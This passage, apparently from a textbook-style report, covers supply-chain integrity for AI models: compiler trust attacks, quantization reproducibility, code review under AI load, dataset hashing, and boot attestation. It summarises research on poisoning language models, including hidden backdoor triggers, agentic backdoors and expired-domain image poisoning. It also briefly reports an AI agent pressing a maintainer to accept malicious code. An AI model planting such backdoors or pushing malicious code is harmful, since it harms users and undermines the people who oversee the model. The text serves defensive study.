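Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler is the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Most compilers are written in the language they translate, so people use the old version of a compiler to build the new one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of that:

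1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker builds this compiler, installs it and restores the original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to every login program. If a user rebuilds the compiler from clean source, the installed compiler inserts the changes into the new compiler too. Reproducible builds don't help, because everyone who starts with the same compiler gets the same harmful bytes.

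David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the suspect one. He published it in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 dissertation.

1. The checker translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result differs from the suspect compiler byte for byte, because the two compilers produce different machine code. But if the second compiler is honest, the result does what the source code specifies.
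2. The checker uses this result to translate the same source code again.
3. If the suspect compiler is also honest, it does what the source code specifies too, so both should produce the same bytes from the same input. The checker therefore compares the output of step 2 with the suspect compiler itself, which somebody built from that source code with an earlier copy of itself.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's attack, the output of step 2 lacks it, so the bytes differ. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a major open-source compiler, and showed that it detected a compiler he knew to be malicious. The second compiler can be slow or have backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect this translation. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant matching code in both compilers. The method requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't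 check whether the source code is harmless.

A language model that writes training examples for its successor could, in principle, pass on a hidden habit much as Thompson's compiler does. Wheeler's method has no direct equivalent here, because two different models would write different examples, and their successors would have different weights, even if neither model had a hidden habit.

### Changes nobody can read

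Version control works as well for models as it does for programs. The clinic can put the hash of each set of weights in a commit, next to the training settings and the hash of the data. But a reviewer can't check the weights by reading them. Fine-tuning can change most of the eight billion numbers slightly, and a reviewer would learn no more from a list of these changes than from a compressed file in xz. The clinic can review the settings, the training program and a sample of the records, but it has to run the model on test letters to find out what the new weights do.

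Passing a test says surprisingly little about rare behavior. Suppose a model writes a harmful reply with probability p on each letter, and the clinic tests it on n letters picked at random from its mail. The chance that all n replies are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the clinic can rule out only those values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, the same as for the clinic's voting group. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that sends 200 letters a day.

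| Test letters, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Harmful letters a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 2,150 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 220 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 22 |

The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't show that. If one letter fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. If the clinic then trains the model further to fix the problem, the weights change, so the clinic has to start counting again with letters it didn't use for the fix.

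The calculation assumes that the test letters resemble those the agent will receive, and that somebody can reliably recognize a harmful reply. A backdoor violates the first assumption because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. If the trigger is a particular string of eight lowercase letters, it is one of about 209 billion possibilities, and random testing would almost certainly never find it.

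### Re-deriving a quantized model

Quantization is the one step in the clinic's pipeline that closely resembles an ordinary build. A program takes the weights and some settings and produces a smaller file, so in principle anyone could repeat it and compare hashes. This check matters most for people who download a model that someone else has quantized, because the developer's signature doesn't cover the smaller file. The person who quantized the model can sign that file, but a dishonest person could also sign altered weights.

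*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often outsiders could repeat the step with files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. GGUF's common 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. In a simplified version with a scale of 0.08, the weights 0.11, −0.32 and 0.48 are stored as 1, −4 and 6, which the program reads back as 0.08, −0.32 and 0.48.

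The quantization program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to prioritize the weights that matter most.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could get the original weights and the importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantization program's version and the environment in which it was built and run. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the files. Nineteen model pages listed the llama.cpp version, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

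This result is partly due to the file format, which has no field for the build environment. In 148 cases an outsider could get the original weights and any importance matrix, though the count falls to 111 if the repository had to supply the full-precision weights. So the figure of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers write down, and some of the files may still be reproducible by guesswork.

To see what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight files from four repositories, one 4-bit and one 8-bit version of each model. All four came from the same publisher, who had named the llama.cpp version and supplied the full-precision weights and importance matrices. With standard settings, only one of the eight files came out identical, and none of the 4-bit ones did. Two missing settings explained most of the failures:

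- **The precision of each part.** The publisher had named a standard 4-bit format but stored some parts of the newer models more precisely. Liu and Tsai could read the actual choices from the published file.
- **How the processor rounds.** A processor can compute a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, or in two operations that round twice. Near a tie, the difference can make the program choose another scale. In the recent versions of llama.cpp, the standard build for PC processors used two operations, while the one for Arm processors, such as those in recent Apple computers, used one.

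With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a PC processor and five on an Arm processor. Two of the three Arm failures were harmless, because the program had only used different codes to store blocks of zeros. The file that failed on both processors came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the exact processor that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six build configurations, and none reproduced the file.

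An outsider also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same weights and sample text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Using it in place of the original changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights.

The rounding problem can be fixed with little effect on the model's predictions. When Liu and Tsai made every build use two operations, PC and Arm processors produced identical files in all four formats they tested with a recent version. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of average prediction error in which lower is better, was 10.750 instead of 10.744. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting its default. Liu and Tsai also propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Independent rebuilders could then publish their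 results in a transparency log, and ordinary users would only have to look them up.

### Why a close match is not enough

Insisting on identical bits guards against tampering that a check allowing small differences could miss. In one comparison, an honest rebuild on a different platform changed only 0.22% of the weights, typically by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. An attacker who moves randomly chosen 4-bit weights by one step changes each by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a simple statistic can tell the two apart if enough weights are altered. But a checker who doesn't know which platform the publisher used has to allow for larger differences between honest rebuilds. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million random edits could then go unnoticed in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

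A targeted attack is harder to detect. Liu and Tsai edited only the numbers that represent one chosen word and kept every edit below a tenth of a standard deviation. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the change. The method changed the answer on two of three test prompts. The experiment was small, but one success is enough to show that a file can be very close to the original and still behave differently.

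Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. The clinic's eight billion weights form about 31 million groups of 256. If an attacker alters ten groups, a checker who re-derives 1% of them has about a 10% chance of finding any. Raising the chance to 95% would require re-deriving 26% of the groups. The checker may as well re-derive them all, since that takes only an ordinary computer and no training.

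Exact re-derivation can't detect malicious original weights. Attackers can prepare full-precision weights that behave well in tests and turn harmful only after quantization. An honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file bit for bit and report a match. The rebuild would also match if the publisher deliberately chose a harmful importance matrix, since the signed list would identify the matrix but not show whether it was safe.

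The trial covered one publisher and a few models, so it shows that re-derivation can work but not how often it would. The clinic is in a better position than most because it quantizes its own model. It can record the version, the rounding setting and the precision of each part, keep the importance matrix, and repeat the quantization on a second machine. That would catch an infected quantization program on the first machine, much as a second build would have caught the SolarWinds attack, but not if the clinic had copied the infected program to both machines.

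### More code than people can review

Changes to the programs around the model are still readable, but someone has to read them, and AI tools have made code much faster to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. By April 2026, the company had labeled about 90% of proposed changes as written by AI. The total number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

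| Share of proposed changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes also tripled, roughly nine times as many as before went without human review. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, and developers were not noticeably busier fixing AI-written code. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects. The measures are even less useful for detecting deliberate attacks, because developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and attackers try to keep a backdoor from being noticed. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on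 spending, so its figures are probably higher than the industry average.

The findings from public repositories are less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those without any trace of AI.

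Many reviewers now use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, found that 79% of developers used it to understand a change or guide their review. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the task, let it write review comments on its own. Most (89%) checked whether such comments were valid. That check finds false alarms, but not flaws that the AI didn't report.

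There is little evidence on how many flaws AI reviewers catch. He and colleagues did not measure this, and they write that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. A company could plant known flaws in real changes and count how many the reviewer reports. By the rule of three, a reviewer that finds all 100 planted flaws might still miss up to 3% of similar ones. As with model votes, an attacker with access to the reviewer can keep rewriting a change until it passes, and two models may miss the same flaws.

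Human reviewers can stop an AI attacker. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. Reviewers have limited time, so He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. At the clinic, a person should read every change to the database's access rule and the dose check, because both are short, rarely change and protect patients even when the model fails.

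## Integrity of training data

Nobody can read all the text and pictures in a large training set the way a reviewer can read a change to a program. Developers can at least check that they are training on the same data that somebody collected and looked at. A hash is enough for this, as long as someone computed it at that time.

### What a dataset hash proves

*Public Battery Field Data* (2026), a collection of measurements from batteries in use, hashed 7,209 files from 37 published datasets. For 5,935 of the files, the original host had published its own checksum, and every one matched, so those files are the ones the hosts published. For the other files, the new hash only lets later users confirm that they have the version used in the collection. If someone had altered such a file before it was downloaded for the collection, the hash would match the altered version.

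The best time to hash data is right after someone has checked it and before anyone else can change it. The publisher should also sign the whole list of hashes, or the root of a Merkle tree over them. If each item only has its own hash, an attacker could remove some items and the rest would still match their hashes.

### Datasets that consist of web addresses

LAION-5B, an image dataset, is a list of five billion web addresses with captions. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules make copies hard to distribute, so each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the curators collected them.

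As the section on signing explained, an attacker can buy an expired domain name and put different pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured what this would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its curators spent collecting it.

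An attacker can succeed by changing a tiny share of the training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of trials. They also bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied, logged the visitors, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had actually used the attack.

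Carlini and colleagues asked the maintainers to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, did so, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three newer datasets came out without hashes after the researchers published their warning. Two old collections of celebrity faces already had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images did not check them.

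Hash checks also reject harmless changes. If a website resizes or recompresses an image, its hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

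A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking it would keep more of the pictures. But an attacker can design a harmful picture with the expected perceptual hash, so the check gives little protection against a deliberate attack. Storing a copy of every picture avoids the problem if the curators can afford it and the law allows it.

Some datasets are still distributed as lists of web addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that downloads Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs. The program rejects incomplete files and error pages returned as images, and replaces each dead link with another from the list. These checks would not detect that someone had replaced the original picture with another complete, valid one. Two people who run the program a year apart will also get different pictures under the same dataset name.

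### A correct hash of a vandalized page

Wikipedia avoids the problem of changing links by publishing complete copies of its articles, so everyone can download the same file and check its hash. But the hash only protects the articles as they were when Wikipedia made the copy.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues found that the program that copied Wikipedia went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. About a third of corrections took more than an hour, so a harmful edit made just before the program reached an article would often be copied. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles in one copy, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large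 scale.

Delaying copies of Wikipedia protects them from vandalism better than hashing them. If Wikipedia held each copy back for a day and applied the corrections that trusted moderators made in that time, it would remove about 90% of the vandalism, while a five-minute delay would remove 50%.

### Poison in ordinary documents

An attacker can also publish harmful text openly and wait for a developer to collect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines this attack in public comment sections. It presents a method for estimating whether planted comments survive the crawling and filtering that turn web pages into training data, and concludes that the attack is feasible. A page with planted comments would pass checks of its hash and origin, because both are genuine.

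Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as usual. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

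The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

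Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference.

The study does not show that 250 documents are enough for every attack. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

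In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The poisoned text planted a backdoor that made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training, and it was stronger in larger models. Ordinary ability tests did not reveal it.

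Hu and colleagues also tried the attack with far less poison, using 2,500 short documents that together contained about as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. The backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though the agent got 32 attempts at each. This was a single training run, but it suggests that teaching a model complex behaviors takes more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish.

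*SilentCall* (2026), which tested hidden tool use, also found that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor takes hold. But too many can expose the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the models misbehaved even without the trigger.

It is less clear whether later training on clean data removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 were enough to make a model answer more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further training on clean preference data, which shows the model pairs of answers and marks the better one, deactivated the backdoor. Preference data from the same public collection had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' backdoor. A likely explanation is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, the behavior the first backdoor had disabled,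 but has little to do with operating a computer.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Most backdoors escape testing because nobody happens to try the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect at all. Their simpler construction uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank orders a model from a dishonest supplier to approve or reject loan applications.

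1. The supplier trains an ordinary model and creates a key pair.
2. The supplier adds a step that treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives its ordinary answer.

The bank can test as many applications as it likes without seeing a difference, because finding an application that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature. But anyone who can look inside the model will find the signature check.

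The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works for one type of model, which transforms its inputs with random numbers before learning from them. The supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and contain a secret pattern.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can distinguish a backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. Like the security of digital signatures, this result depends on the unproven but widely accepted assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Later studies, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), extended the result.

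The attacker also has to control more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't plant a backdoor with a cryptographically hidden trigger just by choosing the labels of the training examples (the answers they teach). Suppose an attacker uses 500 labeled examples to teach a model which inputs should trigger the backdoor. If the model then reacts correctly to new inputs, it has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with 500 similar examples could run the same training process and learn the rule too. If the rule were too hard to learn, the attack would fail.

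Kaneko's argument assumes that the defender already has inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding those inputs is usually the hard part. The argument therefore shows that a defender can reconstruct a trigger rule after an incident, but not that anyone can find the backdoor beforehand.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) proposes methods based on random self-reducibility, which means that you can work out the answer to one question from the answers to random other questions.

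For example, suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but a backdoor makes it return 100 for the input 7. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 12, and enters 19 (7 + 12) and 12 instead. The model returns 57 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never enters the trigger, and the attacker can't predict which numbers the user will enter.

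This works because multiplication by 3 has a simple structure. Goldwasser's methods likewise need the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, at least approximately. The methods don't need access to the weights, but the clinic can't use them for its agent because replies to patients' letters have no known pattern of this kind.

Practical methods of removal have had mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope of destroying the backdoor before the model's useful abilities. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other, reduced the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Heavy pruning made another backdoor, which caused models to write negative replies, more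 effective. Its success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the models' knowledge fell to the level of random guessing.

### How well detection works

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, looks for pieces of poisoned training text that a model has memorized. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the clinic's test letters. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes a single fixed trigger phrase, so it is not designed for triggers scattered through a text.

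The ToxScreen benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The tester has a model's weights and knows what kind of bad behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean version to compare with. The simplest method searched for the trigger by trying about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranking them by how often they caused the behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. Three methods that gradually adjust a piece of text to provoke the behavior never found the trigger, but found general ways to make the model misbehave.

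The 14 successes are limited evidence for the method because the researchers always included the trigger in the list of candidates. In one model, 97% of random words had the same effect as the trigger, so its first-place ranking there was meaningless. The method also can't cover longer triggers, since 24,000 words can form 576 million two-word phrases.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal signals while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on these signals could recognize when a backdoor was about to act. The best classifiers scored an input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. Researchers had inserted these backdoors themselves, so results on a real attacker's model could be worse. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal signals also identified triggers almost perfectly, but suppressing those signals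 did not always stop the backdoor behavior.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning itself can activate a backdoor, so even a thorough test of a downloaded model may miss it. The clinic should therefore repeat its safety tests after training the model on its own records.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) created a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records inside a file, such as a photograph or video, that describe who made the file, which tools they used, and how they edited it. The record also includes a hash of the content.

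As with any signed statement, the claims in a valid credential may be false. In 2025, someone discovered a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III camera that let people combine a real photograph with a fake one and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates, according to the encyclopedia article *Content Credentials*.

Credentials also get lost easily. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* explains that many social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and X, delete all the metadata in a picture when someone uploads it. They do this to every file, so an honest photographer's credential disappears along with the location and camera settings. The picture looks the same, but nobody can check its history from the file.

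Most pictures never had a credential. The news industry's standards body, IPTC, checks images from the web for credentials. By July 2026, its *C2PA content credentials* had reported them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. If half of all pictures are genuine, 0.22% of the genuine ones have credentials, and none of the fakes do, then a picture without a credential has a 49.95% chance of being genuine, compared with 50% before the check.

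A missing credential is a sign of a problem if every file is supposed to have one. If a clinic trains a model on photographs of wounds and takes all of them with its own signing cameras, it can reject any photograph without a credential.

### Data written by a model

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning data that another model produced. The clinic might ask a large commercial model to write 5,000 sample replies to patients. The clinic should record the model's name and version, the prompts, the settings and the date, and hash the replies as soon as it receives them. It can't rely on generating them again later, because the provider may have replaced the model, and even the same model may give different answers.

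This record shows where the replies came from, but a person still has to check whether they are right. If the commercial model has the wrong maximum dose for a drug, it may repeat the mistake in every reply that mentions the drug. In the poisoning experiments, a few hundred consistent examples were enough to teach a model a new behavior, and an accidental mistake repeated that often could have a similar effect. Checking the replies with another model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

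The source model may also be following someone else's instructions. Hu and colleagues used a commercial model to write their poisoned documents, which looked like ordinary technical text. A hash or signature from the company that runs the model would have been valid for each one.

Developers who want to keep synthetic data out of their training sets can't rely on labels. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognized some pictures from Meta's image generator as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Plain text is even harder to label, because copying it leaves any attached information behind.

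### The clinic's patient records

Before fine-tuning, the clinic exports its patient records to a file. If it first hashes the records during the export, it cannot use the hashes to detect earlier changes. It is safer for doctors to sign each record when they approve it, and for the clinic to keep a signed list of all approved records.

| Problem in the training records | What catches it | What misses it |
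|---|---|---|
| Someone changes 5 mg to 50 mg after the doctor approved the record | The record's hash or the doctor's signature | A hash from the day of the export |
| Someone deletes records that show a side effect | The signed list of all records | Separate hashes of the remaining records |
| An outsider adds a record of a visit that never happened | The missing signature | A check that the dose is plausible |
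| A doctor signs a false record on purpose | A comparison with the appointment book or the pharmacy | Hashes and signatures |
| A clerk types 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the doctor approves it | A dose limit or a comparison with the prescription | Hashes and signatures |

Doctors also need to correct real mistakes, and each correction changes the hash, just as resizing a picture does. The clinic can require a signature for each correction and keep the old version, so that an auditor can see who changed what.

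For records that are false but properly signed, someone has to read them. If k of the records are harmful and the clinic reads a randomly chosen fraction f, the chance of coming across at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 50 of 40,000 records are harmful, a random 1% sample has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the clinic would have to read about 2,300 records, and the reader would still have to recognize the harmful one.

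An insider may need even fewer than 50. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of additional weights that many users train instead of changing the whole model. In a model with 7 billion weights, the backdoor began to work at between 3 and 15 poisoned examples. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 96%, so an ordinary test would not have raised suspicion. If 15 of the clinic's 40,000 records were harmful, it would have to read about 7,200 records to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

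The clinic can more easily find some of these records by looking for patterns, such as an unusual phrase that appears in several records with similar replies, or one employee who entered an unexpected number of them. A careful insider can avoid creating either pattern.

If the clinic later finds a false record, its signed lists show which versions of the model were trained on it. Deleting the record doesn't remove what those versions learned from it, so the clinic has to retrain without the record or go back to weights from before it was added.

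## Restarting from a known-good state

Going back to earlier weights is one example of restarting from a known-good state, which is a common repair. When a server malfunctions and nobody knows why, its operators restart it, and this often fixes the problem. It works if the stored software is free of the fault and nothing left on the machine brings the fault back.

### Starting a machine from checked software

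When the clinic's server powers on, it runs a chain of programs. The firmware, stored on the main board, loads a small program called the bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the operating system starts the program that serves the model. An intruder who replaces an early program in this chain controls everything that loads after it.

Secure boot uses signatures to control which software a machine starts. The firmware holds a list of public keys and runs a bootloader only if one of those keys verifies the bootloader's signature. The bootloader then checks the kernel in the same way. Nothing checks the first piece of firmware, so it belongs to the trusted computing base.

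According to the NSA, the US National Security Agency, the usual factory settings block unsigned boot software but accept many mainstream operating systems. A successful start therefore shows that the software came from an accepted signer, but not that the clinic chose it. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) tells organizations to check their settings, and names three reasons:

- PKFail: manufacturers shipped devices with a test key whose private half had leaked, so anyone who had it could approve boot software.
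- BlackLotus: this malware installed an old, genuinely signed bootloader with a known flaw, because nobody had revoked it yet.
- BootHole: a popular bootloader read its settings from an unsigned file, and a malformed file could take it over.

Signed models have the same weak points, namely stolen keys, old versions and unsigned files.

Measured boot records what ran, whether or not anyone approved it. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that programs can't set directly. A program can only extend a register, which changes its value to

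new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage).

The register starts at zero when the power comes on. If b, k and s are the hashes of the genuine bootloader, kernel and serving program, a normal start goes as follows:

1. The firmware hashes the bootloader before running it, and the register becomes R₁ = H(0, b).
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, and the register becomes R₂ = H(R₁, k).
3. The operating system hashes the serving program, and the register becomes R₃ = H(R₂, s).

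Suppose an intruder has replaced the bootloader with one whose hash is b′. The firmware records b′ before the new bootloader runs, so the register then holds H(0, b′). The new bootloader can misreport later stages, for example by recording the genuine kernel's hash when it loads a different kernel. But to reach R₂ it would need a value x for which H(H(0, b′), x) equals H(R₁, k), which would be a collision. It can't remove b′, because the extend operation is a one-way hash, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. Loading the same programs in a different order also gives a different final value. Restarting sets the register back to zero, but then the firmware measures the bootloader again.

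The final value does not show which programs ran, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the hashes. Anyone can recompute the chain from the log and compare the result with the register, and an edited log will not match. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* contrasts this check of what has already run with a use planned in advance, in which the TPM releases a secret, such as the key to the clinic's disk, only if the register holds a value the clinic calculated beforehand. The TPM can also sign the register's value for someone elsewhere, which is the basis of remote attestation.

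The result depends on the program that takes the first measurement. *Measured Boot*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, explains that coreboot usually starts measuring before the TPM is ready, keeps the first hashes in a log and passes them to the chip later. Any code that runs in between could presumably change the hashes, so the clinic has to trust that code too. coreboot uses a separate register for data that changes between starts, which keeps the main register predictable.

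Both methods examine a program as it loads. If an intruder takes over the serving program an hour later, through a flaw in how it reads mail, the signatures remain valid and the register keeps its value. A restart removes an intruder who exists only in memory, but it leaves the flaw. Mirai, malware that infected hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, disappeared from a device when its owner restarted it, but often reinfected it within minutes unless the owner also changed the password.

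The chain usually ends with the operating system. The clinic can lengthen it by having the serving program hash the weights, chat template and settings as it loads them, and extend a register with each hash. The clinic can then check that a restart used the files it chose.

### Why restarting works

Many faults do harm only through the state a program builds up while it runs. For example, a program may never release memory it has finished using, or two of its parts may get stuck waiting for each other. Restarting clears that state. The bug stays in the code, but it may take days or an unlucky coincidence for it to cause trouble again.

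*Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) gives two reasons to rely on restarts. A restart returns a program to its starting state, which is often the state its developers understand and have tested best. It also works without help from the broken program. Up to 80% of the bugs that appear in running systems have no fix available at the time, so operators often have no better option than to restart.

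To make restarts less disruptive, Candea and colleagues built an auction website from small components that could restart separately. They simulated 500 users and injected three faults, ten minutes apart.

| | Restarting the faulty component | Restarting the whole server program |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Average number of failed requests per recovery | 78 | 3,917 |
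| Other functions of the site | Kept working | Stopped |

The recovery program tried the smallest restart first. If restarting a component didn't help, it restarted larger and larger parts, ending with the operating system, and called a person if that failed too.

Restarting a single component makes so few requests fail that operators don't need to be sure anything is wrong before doing it. Fifty component restarts cause about 3,900 failed requests, roughly the same as one restart of the whole program. Even if 49 of the 50 were false alarms, users would be no worse off than after one full restart.

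A component can restart safely only if it holds no data that must survive the restart. Candea and colleagues call software designed this way crash-only, because it can crash at any time and still recover quickly. Its components keep all important data in dedicated stores, such as a database. If a caller finds that a component is restarting, it waits a moment and tries again. Components borrow memory and other resources for a limited time, so the system gets them back even if the borrower has crashed.

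The researchers could find no systematic study of real faults, so they used artificial ones, chosen on advice from people in industry. When they replaced data with wrong but valid values, such as by swapping two users' identity numbers, a restart usually got the site running again, but someone often had to correct the database by hand. Restarting the whole program was no better in these cases.

Such faults were also hard to detect because they produced no error message. To find them, the researchers sent each request to a second, known-good copy of the site and compared the answers.

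### Restarting replicas on a schedule

A server with a Byzantine fault may give correct answers until the attacker controls enough other servers to do damage, so waiting for a visible fault is dangerous. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system that restarts every replica on a timer, whether or not anything seems wrong:

1. The timer, which software can't change, hands control to a small program in read-only memory.
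2. This program saves the replica's data and restarts the machine from a write-protected disk.
3. The replica changes the keys for its messages, since an attacker may have copied the old ones. A separate chip holds its private key and never reveals it.
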